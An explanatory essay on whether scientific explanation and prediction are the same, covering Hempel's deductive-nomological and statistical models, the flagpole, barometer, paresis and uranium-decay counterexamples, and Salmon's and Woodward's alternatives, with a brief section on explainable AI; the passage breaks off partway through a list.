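# Scientific Explanation and Prediction: Whether They Are the Same, and What an Explanation Connects

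## The claim that explaining and predicting are the same

A scientific explanation is an account of why something happened, or why things of some kind regularly happen. A scientific prediction is a conclusion about something that the person drawing it does not yet know. Philosophers have long counted both among the main aims of science, and in the mid-twentieth century many thought they were the same activity. An astronomer who works out why last year's eclipse happened and one who works out when the next will happen do the same calculation with different dates. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave this view its classic form in 1948. Much of what philosophers have since written about explanation began as an attempt to find out what was wrong with this view.

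Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, called the sentence describing what someone wants explained the explanandum, and the set of sentences that do the explaining the explanans. Both terms stuck, and both refer to sentences, not events in the world. This matters because an event has endlessly many features, and a request to explain it is unclear until someone picks one out. Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, gave the example of the aurora borealis. A person who asks for an explanation of the aurora may have any of several explananda in mind. They may want to know why it appears mostly at high northern latitudes, why its frequency follows the eleven-year sunspot cycle, or why its light contains the spectral lines of rare atmospheric gases.

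In everyday speech a prediction is about the future, and Hempel and Oppenheim used the word that way. But a prediction can also be about the past. A geologist who expects a certain layer of rock to contain a certain fossil is talking about an animal that died millions of years ago, and she can be wrong just as a weather forecaster can. Heather Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, therefore defined prediction by what the predictor knows. On her definition, a claim about a past event is a prediction if the person making it does not know whether the event took place, even if someone else does. She contrasted prediction with accommodation, where the evidence was already available when someone developed the explanatory account. The distinction matters for testing because nobody can adjust a theory to fit a result she has not seen. In modern statistics, researchers commonly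 hide part of a finished data set and ask for forecasts of the hidden part. These forecasts are also predictions on Douglas's definition, even though the results are already recorded.

### Explanation as deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim began with the example of a mercury thermometer placed quickly into hot water. The mercury column drops for a moment before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the column drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass does, and the column rises. They found two kinds of statement in this account. Some describe particular conditions: the tube is glass, it is partly filled with mercury, and it is now in hot water. Others are general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together the statements entail that the mercury will fall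 and then rise.

From examples like this they drew what philosophers now call the deductive-nomological model, or DN model ("nomological" comes from *nomos*, the Greek word for law). An explanation, on this model, is an argument. Its premises are statements of particular conditions, C1 to Ck, and laws, L1 to Lr, and its conclusion is the explanandum, E. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound one:

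- E must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must need them.
- The premises must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test them.
- The premises must be true.

The condition about testing is redundant, as Hempel and Oppenheim more or less admitted, because premises that entail a statement about an observable phenomenon can already be tested. The condition about laws is needed to exclude valid arguments that explain nothing. Hempel later gave the example "The soap bubbles first expanded and then receded; therefore the soap bubbles first expanded".

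They hesitated over whether the premises of an explanation must be true. They considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the premises. They rejected this because an account that fit all the evidence of its day, but was later refuted, would once have been a correct explanation and then have stopped being one. They thought it more sensible to conclude that it had never been correct. They did not present the model as new, and named John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper among their forerunners. They meant it to cover the explanation of laws by more general laws as well as the explanation of single events.

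Hempel never managed to define "law" to his own satisfaction. A law must be a true general statement, but not every true general statement is a law. He compared "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald", supposing both to be true. The statement about gases supports the further claim that the oxygen in this cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it. The statement about the school board gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. The gas law can also help to explain why some oxygen expanded, while membership of the board cannot explain anyone's baldness. Hempel conceded that these contrasts show the difference but do not define it, since claims about what would have happened are as puzzling as laws.

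The difficulty is greater outside physics. Biologists routinely use Mendel's law of segregation in their explanations. According to this law, each of the two forms of a gene has a 0.5 chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. The law has known exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports that philosophers disagree about whether it is a law. If it is not, either the explanations that use it are defective or explanation does not require laws.

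### Copper in water

In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* and the chapter that follows it, Bas van Fraassen (1980) complained that philosophers of explanation kept returning to the same few examples, and he offered some plainer ones like those in school textbooks. In the simplest, someone places two kilograms of copper at 60° C in three kilograms of water at 20° C. After a while the copper and water both reach 22.5° C, then cool together to the temperature of the surrounding air. One could ask for an explanation of several things here, and van Fraassen asked why the shared temperature is 22.5° C.

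The specific heat of a substance is the amount of heat that one kilogram of it takes in or gives up for each degree of change. For water the figure is 1 and for copper it is 0.1. Call the shared temperature T. The copper cools by 60 − T degrees and the water warms by T − 20 degrees. Energy is conserved, so the heat that the copper loses equals the heat that the water gains:

0.1 × 2 × (60 − T) = 1 × 3 × (T − 20)

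Multiplying out gives 12 − 0.2T = 3T − 60, so 3.2T = 72 and T = 22.5. Each side then equals 7.5 units of heat. The result is close to the water's starting temperature because three kilograms of water take fifteen times as much heat per degree as two kilograms of copper.

This example has all the parts of the DN model. The conservation of energy is a law, and the specific heats are general facts about copper and water. The masses and starting temperatures are the particular conditions, and the explanandum follows by algebra. Suppose a student does this sum before she drops the copper in, writes down 22.5, and then reads the thermometer. Her teacher reads the thermometer first, then does the sum to find out why it gives that reading. The student has predicted the temperature and the teacher has explained it, but their written calculations are the same.

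The equation balances only on the easily missed premise that no heat escapes to the air or the vessel before the copper and the water reach the same temperature. Heat does escape, since the mixture ends up at room temperature, so using the equation means assuming that the early losses are too small to matter. Hempel made the general point in 1965 that laws and a description of the present are never enough for a forecast in astronomy. The forecaster also needs a premise about the time in between, for example that no unexpected comet will collide with Mars. The teacher can look back and check that nothing disturbed the water, while the student has to assume that nothing will. They may therefore have different evidence for the premises, but their arguments are identical, and Hempel and Oppenheim's claim is about the arguments.

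### The symmetry thesis and its two halves

Hempel and Oppenheim make the claim in one paragraph of their 1948 paper. They say that the same analysis, including all four conditions, applies to prediction as well as to explanation, and that the difference between them "is of a pragmatic character". People call a derivation of E an explanation if they already know that E is true and then supply the laws and conditions, and a prediction if they start with the laws and conditions and derive E before the event. They conclude that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its explanans, if taken into account in time, "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon under consideration". Philosophers later called this the symmetry thesis.

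The claim that explaining and predicting are the same rules out many statements that people commonly accept as explanations. Hempel and Oppenheim held that "the car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" does not, as it stands, explain the accident, because nobody could have predicted it from the blowout alone. The statement contains no laws and leaves out most of the relevant conditions. They made the same objection to critics who trace the peculiarities of an artist's work to a neurosis. Such a remark may point to a correlation worth investigating, but it gives no sufficient basis for predicting the peculiarities.

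In 1965 Hempel split the thesis into two independent claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and the second is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

Hempel defended the step from explanation to prediction. For DN explanations he thought it almost trivial, since premises that entail E today would have entailed it last week too. But he held it for explanations of every kind, because a rational answer to "Why did this happen?" must contain information showing that the event was to be expected, either definitely or with reasonable probability. Without that information, he argued, nobody would have an adequate reason to accept the answer as showing why the event occurred. He maintained that a good answer to the question of why something is the case is always also a possible answer to the question of what grounds there are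 for believing it. This half of the thesis is false if there are good explanations of events that nobody had reason to expect, even with every relevant fact in hand.

Hempel was much less sure about the step from prediction to explanation, and he left it as an open question. He had sounded more confident in a 1958 essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, where he wrote that explanations, predictions and "postdictions" (inferences to past events) all have the same logical character. In 1964 he added a footnote to that essay mentioning "certain qualifications".

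Suppose someone finds copper in water, both at 22.5° C, and wants to know how hot the copper was when it went in. They know both masses and that the water started at 20° C. The water has gained 7.5 units of heat. Two kilograms of copper lose that much by cooling 37.5 degrees, so the copper went in at 60° C. This is a prediction in Douglas's sense, and it deduces a true conclusion from true premises that include a law, but it does not seem to explain why the copper was at 60° C.

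### When the laws are statistical

The 1948 paper dealt only with laws that hold without exception. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) added an inductive mode of explanation and prediction, which he developed at length in 1965. A statistical law in its simplest form is a statement that p(G, F) = r, which means roughly that in the long run a proportion r of events of kind F are also of kind G. For instance, a slightly irregular die might show an ace with a probability of 0.15. This statement about the die is more than a tally of past throws, because it also covers future throws and throws that nobody will ever make.

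Hempel's standard example is a patient, John Jones, who recovered from a severe streptococcal infection after receiving large doses of penicillin. There is no law that every such patient recovers, but Hempel supposed a statistical law on which the probability of recovery is close to 1. This law and the facts of Jones's treatment make his recovery practically certain, but they don't entail it, since he could have been one of the few patients for whom penicillin doesn't work.

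Hempel held that the conclusion must be "Jones recovers", not "It is practically certain that Jones recovers". The words "practically certain" describe how strongly the premises support the conclusion. They can't be part of the conclusion because a statement is certain or likely only in relation to some body of evidence, and different evidence about Jones might make the same recovery unlikely. Hempel called arguments of this kind inductive-statistical explanations, or IS explanations.

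The premises of an IS explanation must make the event highly probable. If penicillin had given Jones less than an even chance of recovering, then on Hempel's account nobody could explain his recovery by citing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Hempel also gives the example of drawing a ball from an urn that holds 999 white balls and one black one. The contents of the urn and the way of drawing explain a white ball, but a black ball has no IS explanation, because they give it a probability of only 0.001. Yet anyone who understands how a white ball came out seems to understand just as well how a black one did. Hempel could not relax the requirement and still hold that every explanation could have served as a prediction, because premises that give an event one chance in a thousand would have been no use for predicting it.

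### Why the thesis appealed to empiricists

Hempel was a logical empiricist, and logical empiricism grew out of the logical positivism of the 1920s and 1930s. The positivists had wanted to admit only claims that logic or experience could settle, so explanation was a problem for them. Douglas recounts that before 1948 many philosophers placed it outside science, in metaphysics or theology. Yet scientists were getting revolutionary results from theories about atoms, fields and genes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes how strict empiricists had to reject unobservable things on principle, but could hardly deny the value of theories that were full of them.

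The DN model described explanation using only sentences, deduction and general regularities. It did not need causation as a basic notion. Hempel and Oppenheim allowed that certain conditions "cause" an event, but they meant only that, by the relevant laws, an event of that kind follows whenever conditions of that kind occur. And if an explanation differs from a prediction only in being given after the event, then anyone who accepts prediction as a proper aim of science should accept explanation too.

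The model also offered a way to unite the sciences. Hempel and Oppenheim applied it to the autumn of 1946, when cotton prices fell so steeply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago had to suspend trading. Newspapers blamed a large speculator in New Orleans who had started selling and smaller ones who panicked and followed him. Hempel and Oppenheim treated this account as a DN explanation that left out its laws, among them some form of the law of supply and demand and some regularities in how people protect their money. They admitted that nobody could yet state those laws precisely, which matters because without them nobody could have used the explanation to predict the fall.

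In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim claimed more than that explanation and prediction share a logical form. They wrote that "potential predictive force" gives scientific explanation its importance, because it enables people to anticipate events and to some extent control them. The paragraph containing this claim still appears in the 1953 anthology version of the paper, *The Logic of Explanation*, but Hempel dropped it when he reprinted the paper in his 1965 collection. Douglas, who drew attention to the cut, takes it as a sign that philosophers were starting to push prediction out of the theory of explanation. The long new essay in the same collection partly supports her reading. Hempel opened it with two separate motives for doing science, the practical wish to foresee and control events and a sheer curiosity that he called independent of such concerns, and he tied explanation to the curiosity.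 He had not given up the thesis, however, and the same essay defends at length the step from explanation to prediction.

### A consensus reported in research on AI

The relation between explaining and predicting has since become a practical matter in computing. A learned model is a program whose internal numbers are adjusted until its outputs fit a set of examples. People don't write its rules by hand and often can't work them out afterwards.

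Such a model can predict well even when the people who rely on it don't know why it gives the answers it does. Research on explainable AI (XAI) aims to supply the missing explanations, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme for it. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reviewed findings on explanation from several disciplines for that programme in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, which expands their February 2018 report. Their page on the philosophy of science lists four ways of conceiving explanation: as deductive inference, as causal reasoning about mechanisms, as statistical inference, and from a "relativist/pragmatist" point of view. A few lines later they write, "There is a consensus that explanations relate events to theories", by which they mean that explanations account for particular events or phenomena by reference to theories. The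 only work they cite for this is van Fraassen's *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1977), an eight-page article in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*.

The copper example fits this sentence only in part. The explanation of the 22.5 degrees does rest on a theory of heat, but it rests just as much on two masses and two starting temperatures, which are not theory. Van Fraassen is also an odd source for a consensus that explanation relates two things, a theory and a fact. He wrote in 1980 that to call a theory explanatory of some fact is to assert a relationship between the theory and the fact, but his account in the same book makes explanation a relation between three things: a theory, a fact and a context.

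*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) argues that researchers on explainable AI moved from deductive to statistical models of explanation independently of philosophers, who had made the same move earlier. If that is right, the objections philosophers raised against Hempel may also apply to explanations of learned models. Whether explanations relate events to theories, to something else, or to both depends on what particular explanations turn out to need.

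## The barometer and the flagpole: prediction without explanation

Hempel left open whether every adequate prediction could also serve as an explanation. The calculation that works back from lukewarm water to hot copper is one reason to doubt it, and from about 1958 philosophers produced a series of neater cases. Wesley Salmon collected the best known of them in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of a history of the debate. He thought the existence of a standard set of counterexamples was a tribute to the solidity of Hempel's view.

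### A pole and its shadow

Sylvain Bromberger, a philosopher with a background in linguistics, supplied the most famous case. A vertical flagpole 100 feet high stands on level ground, and the sun is about 53.1° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the ray that just clears the top of the pole meets the ground at the tip of the shadow. The pole, the shadow and this ray form a right-angled triangle, in which the height of the pole divided by the length of the shadow equals the tangent of the sun's angle. The tangent of 53.1° is about 4/3, which gives the shadow:

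shadow = 100 ÷ 4/3 = 75 feet

Now suppose that a surveyor does not know how tall the pole is. She measures the shadow and the sun's angle, and turns the same equation round:

pole = 75 × 4/3 = 100 feet

This is a prediction in Douglas's sense, because the surveyor did not know the height before she calculated it. Both derivations also meet all four DN conditions. The conclusions follow from the premises, and they would not follow without the law that light travels in straight lines. The premises are true, and anyone with a tape measure and a sextant can test them. Yet the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow, while hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the height of the pole. (Van Fraassen later told a story in which a shadow does explain the height of a tower, but in that unusual case the builder chose the height for the shadow it would cast.) Philosophers use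 the term explanatory asymmetry for cases like the flagpole, where the deduction works in both directions but the explanation works in only one.

Astronomers make the surveyor's kind of inference all the time. Light from a galaxy moving away from the earth arrives with its wavelengths stretched towards the red end of the spectrum. At speeds far below that of light, the fraction by which they stretch is roughly the galaxy's speed divided by the speed of light. A red shift of 1 per cent therefore means that the galaxy is receding at about 3,000 kilometres per second. The recession explains the shift, and although the shift is excellent evidence of the galaxy's speed, it doesn't explain why the galaxy is receding.

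Requiring the particular conditions to come before the event would only partly repair the DN model. It would exclude another of Salmon's cases, in which someone deduces a lunar eclipse from later positions of the sun, earth and moon. That deduction is as valid as one from earlier positions, but it does not explain the eclipse. The rule would help little with the flagpole, because the pole and its shadow exist at the same time. Hempel considered a rule of this kind and declined to adopt it.

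### The reading and the storm

The flagpole causes its shadow, but a drop in a barometer's reading and the storm that follows do not cause each other. Salmon supposes, for the sake of argument, a strict law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply. The law and today's drop together entail a storm, so the DN conditions are met again. But the drop does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both.

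Real barometers sometimes give wrong readings, and these errors make it possible to separate the reading from the air pressure. The following figures, invented for illustration, cover 1,000 days.

| Air pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days followed by a storm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Drops | 190 | 171 | 90% |
| Falls | Does not drop | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Does not fall | Drops | 10 | 1 | 10% |
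| Does not fall | Does not drop | 790 | 79 | 10% |

The reading dropped on 200 days, and a storm followed 172 of them (86 per cent). Storms followed only 11 per cent of the other 800 days. Someone with only the barometer would be foolish to ignore it. The reading is statistically relevant to the storm, meaning that learning the reading changes the storm's probability.

Someone who already knows the air pressure, however, learns nothing more about the chance of a storm from the reading. That chance is 90 per cent when the pressure falls and 10 per cent when it doesn't, whether or not the needle moves. The pressure therefore "screens off" the reading from the storm, but the reading does not screen off the pressure. On the 200 days when the needle dropped, the chance of a storm was still 90 per cent if the pressure had fallen and 10 per cent if it hadn't.

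All this depends on the twenty days when the barometer was wrong. If the barometer were perfect, the two middle rows of the table would be empty, and we couldn't tell the reading and the pressure apart with any amount of this kind of data.

Salmon built a theory of explanation from such comparisons, but they can't show whether the barometer helps cause the storm. If a falling needle lowered the air pressure, and the low pressure then brought the storm, the needle would be a cause of the storm, yet the table could be the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a common cause with two effects and a causal chain of three events produce the same relations of statistical relevance. People know from sources other than the table that barometers don't change the air pressure.

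### Pills and spells

In Salmon's best-known example, a man with the same name as Hempel's patient, John Jones, has regularly taken his wife's birth-control pills for a year. No male who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so Jones has not become pregnant. The premises are true and make the result certain, which is more than Hempel required of a statistical explanation, but they don't explain it. The pills affect the probability of pregnancy among women, but among men that probability is zero with or without them, so being male screens off the pills from the result.

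Henry Kyburg gave a similar example. Someone casts a spell on a sample of table salt, which dissolves when placed in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, because all salt does.

These cases are possible because a valid deduction stays valid when a premise is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Salmon's remark that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A defender of the DN model could deny that the statement about men and pills is a law, but would then need a definition of "law" that excludes it, and Hempel had none. Salmon granted that technical devices can keep such arguments out of the DN model. The pills are therefore a weaker objection to the model than the flagpole, because the surveyor's premises contain nothing irrelevant to remove.

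### Hempel's replies

Hempel discussed a case much like the barometer. Koplik spots, small whitish spots on the inside of the cheeks, are an early symptom of measles. If the later symptoms always follow the spots, a doctor can deduce from a child's spots that a fever is coming. Nobody would say that the child had a fever because of the spots. Hempel replied that this reluctance might come from doubt about the law. Perhaps injecting a little measles virus into the cheek could produce the spots without the full disease. The spots would then still be a reliable sign in practice, but "spots are always followed by measles" would not be a law, and the doctor's argument would not meet the DN conditions.

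This reply also works for the barometer, since anyone can force the needle down on a fine day. It doesn't work for the flagpole, because the surveyor relies on the same law as the good explanation, that light travels in straight lines.

For cases like the flagpole, Hempel instead questioned the asymmetry. His example was a simple pendulum 100 centimetres long, which takes two seconds to complete a full swing. The period is 2π√(l/g), where l is the length and g is the acceleration of a falling body, so one can deduce the period from the length or the length from the period. People readily say that the length explains the period and not the reverse. Hempel suggested that they say this because we can change the length at will and so control the period. He objected that we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. As long as the pendulum stays in one place, neither can change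 without the other. He concluded that common sense gives no clear grounds for deciding which of these deductions is an explanation.

Bromberger tried to build the direction of explanation into the model. On his proposal, an explanation supplies the exception to a general rule. "No simple pendulum has this period unless it has this length" is true at any given place, so the length can explain the period. The period cannot explain the length, because "No pendulum has this length unless it is swinging with this period" is false, since a motionless pendulum also has a length. According to Salmon, Paul Teller showed in 1974 that the proposal fails even for the kinds of explanation Bromberger meant it to cover.

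Hempel left the second half of the thesis open mainly because some predictions seem to use no laws. A long record of a coin's tosses is a good basis for predicting the proportion of heads in the next thousand, but it doesn't explain the later result. In Salmon's everyday example, he eats several tasteless figs from one tree and warns a friend not to bother with the next. According to Rudolf Carnap's theory of probability, such inferences rest on logic alone. If Carnap was right, some sound predictions contain no law and so cannot be explanations in Hempel's sense. According to some rival theories, the inference is sound only if the sample was random, and assuming that it was random means assuming a statistical law. The prediction would then be an explanation with one premise unstated. Hempel did not think he could settle the matter in an essay on explanation.

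### Three defences of the thesis

Other philosophers were more willing to defend the thesis as a whole. Adolf Grünbaum, in *Temporally-Asymmetric Principles, Parity between Explanation and Prediction, and Mechanism Versus Teleology*, conceded that the past and the future differ physically. Things carry reliable traces of what has happened to them but, with few exceptions, none of what will happen to them. A footprint on a beach, for example, shows that somebody walked there earlier. The exceptions Grünbaum allowed include written predictions and a class of other advance indicators, to which a falling barometer seems to belong. Because of this asymmetry, people can often know that a past event happened without knowing why, but they usually need laws to know about a future event. A believer in symmetry can accept this, because the thesis is about arguments, not about how people come to know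 that the explanandum is true.

Critics complained that Grünbaum's defence replaced Hempel's thesis about scientific explanation with a wider one about scientific understanding in general. Even if he fully established the wider thesis, Bromberger's cases would still count against the original. These critics accept that explanation and prediction are sometimes symmetrical, and deny only that they always are. The example of copper in water fits their position. The calculation that gives 22.5 degrees both predicts and explains, while the one that works back to 60 degrees only predicts.

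Angel, in *Explanation and Prediction*, argued that the reaction against Hempel and Oppenheim was a step backwards for the philosophy of science. He held that the symmetry thesis follows from the hypothetico-deductive account of theories, on which scientists test a theory by deducing observable consequences from it. If so, giving up the thesis means giving up that account as well. This gives the barometer example larger consequences but doesn't answer it, because an account that entails a false thesis is itself false, however useful it has been.

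Suchting (1967) seems to have been the most careful of the three. In *Deductive Explanation and Prediction Revisited*, he first reformulated the thesis in more general terms so that some of the published criticisms would no longer apply, then took up the main objections to each half. Defending the thesis this way amounts to admitting that Hempel's wording needed changing.

### What would change if something else did

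In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon noticed that Hempel's 1965 essay gives two conflicting descriptions of explanation. Near the beginning, explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. At the end, it means showing how the event fits into a "nomic nexus", or network of laws. Salmon preferred the second description but wanted to replace the laws with causes. A falling barometer reading gives us good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm.

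To use this answer, one needs a way to tell causes from mere signs, and the philosopher James Woodward proposed a test based on interventions. An intervention changes one variable and affects others only through that variable. On Woodward's account, one variable helps explain another if some intervention on the first would change the second.

Suppose a builder adds 20 feet to the 100-foot flagpole while the sun is at 53.1°. The shadow grows from 75 feet to 90, as the surveyor's equation predicts. Suppose instead that the builder leaves the pole alone and someone shortens the shadow to 60 feet by shining a strong lamp on its far end. The equation now gives a height of 80 feet, but the pole is still 100 feet tall. We can therefore use the equation to predict the shadow even after someone changes the pole's height, but we can rely on it to infer the height only if nobody has interfered with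 the shadow.

The intervention test also gives the right result for the barometer. In the table, storms followed 260 of the 1,000 days. If someone pushes the needle down every morning for the next 1,000 days and the weather behaves as before, storms will follow about 26 per cent of those days, while forecasters who trust the needle will expect 86 per cent. Similarly, John Jones does not become pregnant if he stops taking the pills. The injection Hempel imagined for the Koplik spots is also an intervention in this sense, although he used it to cast doubt on a law, not to identify a cause.

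Woodward's test also answers Hempel's question about the pendulum. Changing the period by changing the length is not an intervention on the period, because it affects the length directly. A proper intervention would have to change the period in some other way, such as by taking the pendulum to the moon, where weaker gravity would increase the period to nearly five seconds while the length stayed at 100 centimetres. Hempel had excluded this possibility by supposing that the pendulum stays in one place.

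So an explanation supports predictions, including predictions about what will happen if somebody acts, which a mere sign cannot support. Douglas suggests that explanation is a tool for generating new predictions, though she does not want to revive the symmetry thesis. Predicting the effects of actions is one clear way in which explanation could be such a tool.

The test sometimes gives a different answer from Salmon's. He holds that sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon but could not explain them, since they knew of no causal connection. But the tides would have been different if the moon had been in a different position, so the sailors were citing a cause. They just had no good reason to think it was one, because for all they knew, something else moved both the moon and the sea, as the atmosphere moves both a barometer's needle and the weather.

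### What the test assumes

The definition of an intervention uses causal words, because the change must "affect" other things "only through" the chosen variable. Woodward accepted that his account doesn't define causation in terms of something simpler. The circularity need not be damaging, because to find out whether the needle affects the weather, I need to know how my hand affects the needle, but I don't need to know already whether the needle affects the weather. Hempel would still not have been satisfied, because he wanted to do without causation as a basic notion.

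The test must also apply where nobody can carry it out. No one can speed up a galaxy to see whether its light becomes redder, for example. A theory about light and motion makes physicists confident that it would, so in such cases the test relies on existing scientific knowledge.

A harder problem is that some explanations may not be causal at all. Hempel thought the pendulum was an example, since one would hardly say that its length *caused* it to have a period of two seconds. Woodward's test can handle this case if one is willing to call the dependence causal. Hempel's example of a light ray is harder to square with the test. According to Fermat's principle of least time, a beam from point A in the air to point B in a block of glass takes the quickest available path. From this law, the two endpoints and the optical properties of air and glass, one can deduce that the beam passes through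 some point C on the way. Hempel saw no clear reason to deny that this explains why the beam passes through C, even though one of the premises is that it later arrives at B. On Woodward's test, the arrival does not explain this, because an obstacle just in front of B would stop the light from arriving, but the beam would still have passed through C.

Physicists also explain things by symmetries, which are unrelated to Hempel's symmetry thesis. In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves something as it was, such as turning a plain ball. A balance with equal weights at equal distances from the pivot stays level because nothing distinguishes its left side from its right. Someone can intervene on the weights and tip the balance, but the explanation also depends on the laws of mechanics treating left and right alike here, and nobody can intervene on a law of nature. French and Saatsi, in *Symmetries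 and explanatory dependencies*, ask what kinds of explanation symmetries provide and which philosophical account can accommodate them. One option is to still require an explanation to show what would have been different under other conditions, but not to require that an intervention make the difference. The flagpole then becomes a problem again, because it is natural to say that if the shadow had been longer, with the sun where it was, the pole would have been taller.

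## Paresis, radioactive decay and evolution: explanation without prediction

The barometer and flagpole examples count only against the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel was much surer of the other half of the symmetry thesis, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked this second claim in his 1959 *Science* article *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory*. Its best-known example is an illness, paresis.

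### An illness that most of the infected escape

General paresis is a late form of syphilis in which the bacterium invades the brain and the patient's memory, judgement and personality gradually deteriorate. Only people who have had syphilis develop it, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by saying that he had untreated syphilis. But few untreated patients ever develop paresis. According to Scriven, whom Hempel quotes, someone who knows only that a man has syphilis should predict that he will *not* get paresis. If he does get it, the syphilis still explains it.

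The best figure for how few untreated syphilis patients develop paresis comes from Oslo. Between about 1890 and 1910, the dermatologist Caesar Boeck withheld mercury, the usual treatment, from some 2,000 patients because of his scientific views about its effects. His successor, Bruusgaard, later traced 473 of them. *The Oslo Study of Untreated Syphilis* (Gjestland, 1955) reports Bruusgaard's finding that 13 of these had developed paresis, a little under 3 per cent.

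Bruusgaard probably didn't miss many cases, because he searched the records of two large asylums and several hospital departments, but his sample is more doubtful. He had assessed 92 of the patients less than ten years after infection, too early to rule out paresis. But even if all 13 cases were among the other 381, the rate would be only 3.4 per cent. Critics also doubted that the people he traced were typical, since 164 of them had died and a later analyst would have expected 88 deaths. If the sick and the dead were easier to trace than the healthy, the true rate was lower still. The Viennese psychiatrists Emil Mattauschek and Alexander Pilcz found 198 cases among 4,134 Austrian officers infected between 1880 and 1900, a higher rate of 4.8 per cent, but even by that figure at least 95 per cent of those infected did not develop paresis.

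Doctors also had to discover that syphilis is the only cause of paresis. In *The Relation of Syphilis to General Paresis* (1894), the New York physician Frederick Peterson reported finding a history of syphilis in only 60 to 70 per cent of cases. He thought that syphilis merely weakened people, and that drink, heredity and mental overstrain then brought on the disease. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of paresis. Their discovery greatly improved the explanation of the disease, but it didn't help anyone predict which syphilis patients would get it. This supports Scriven, because on Hempel's view a better explanation of an event should also be a better basis for predicting it.

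### The missing factor

Hempel replied that untreated syphilis does not by itself explain paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it. He pointed out that only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish Sweepstakes, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why a man won. He said much the same about pneumonia, which most patients survive. Having pneumonia does not explain a patient's death, but having very severe pneumonia while old and weak may explain it. In that case, it would also have been a reason to expect the death.

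On this view the doctor has only a partial explanation of the paresis. Other factors decide which of the infected fall ill, and once medicine has found them it will be able to predict paresis as well as explain it. The comparison with the sweepstakes is a little unfair to the doctor, since the bacterium does the damage to the brain, while a ticket only admits its owner to the draw. Still, the doctor can't say why this patient fell ill and most others didn't. (Van Fraassen later made much of the fact that the answer depends on whom one compares the patient with.)

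Hempel's discussion of skin cancer shows how the missing factor might work. Strong ultraviolet light causes some skin cancers, but most people exposed to it don't get cancer. Suppose that some people are sensitive to radiation, and that sensitive people always develop cancer after heavy exposure. We can then deduce that a woman would develop cancer from this law and the facts that she was sensitive and heavily exposed. But nobody had any reason to think that she was sensitive before she fell ill, and her cancer is now the evidence that she was.

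Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing" because the event they explain provides evidence for one of their premises. They are not circular, because the event is not itself a premise. Astronomers, for example, explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the hydrogen in its atmosphere, though the lines may be their only evidence of the hydrogen. These explanations don't refute the thesis either, because it requires only that an explanation would have served as a prediction if someone had known the premises in time.

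However, the star is a better example than the cancer, because physicists can study hydrogen in a laboratory. "This star contains hydrogen" therefore means much more than "this star has these lines". Until someone finds a separate test for sensitivity, "she was sensitive" means little more than "she was one of those who would get cancer", and the supposed law becomes true by definition. Hempel thought that such a test might be found, and his reply about paresis depends on medicine finding one.

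Some later writers accepted this reply. In the 1979 thesis *A critical analysis of the thesis of the symmetry*, Lee considered paresis and evolutionary theory and rejected both as counterexamples. But even if Lee is right about paresis, the reply works only where there is a missing factor to find.

### An atom with no missing factor

Half of any large collection of uranium-238 atoms will decay in about 4.5 billion years, so a single atom has roughly a one in 6.5 billion chance of decaying in any given year. Neither its age nor its surroundings affect that chance. Suppose one such atom decays tonight and sets off a Geiger counter. As van Fraassen says, we would still say that atomic physics explains this, because the atom was uranium and uranium nuclei are unstable. But nobody could have expected this atom to decay tonight, and according to standard quantum theory it did not differ in any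 way from the atom next to it, which did not decay.

The philosopher N. R. Hanson had made the same objection in 1959. According to Douglas, he held that quantum mechanics adequately explains single events that, according to the theory, no one can predict. Einstein thought the theory must therefore be incomplete, and some physicists still defend versions of it in which hidden details determine when each atom decays. They may be right, but Hempel's thesis is supposed to follow from what explanation is, so it shouldn't depend on which physical theory is correct.

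Hempel could accept that a single improbable decay has no explanation, but this has an odd consequence. A milligram of uranium-238 contains about 2.5 billion billion atoms, and about twelve of them decay every second. At least one is therefore practically certain to decay in the next second, and Hempel's model for statistical laws allows an explanation of that. Suppose exactly one does. Then the event "some atom in this sample decayed" has an explanation, but it happened only because one particular atom decayed, and on Hempel's account that atom's decay has no explanation.

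### Relevance in place of expectation

Salmon dropped the requirement of high probability. On his statistical-relevance model, an explanation isn't an argument. It is a collection of the facts that make a difference to the probability of the event. In symbols, a fact A is relevant to an event E if

P(E | A) ≠ P(E)

where P(E | A) is the probability of E given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three things that a full explanation of this kind must state. Paresis can illustrate them, with an invented city in which one man in ten has untreated syphilis and 3 per cent of those men get paresis:

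- the probability of the event in the whole population, here 0.3 per cent;
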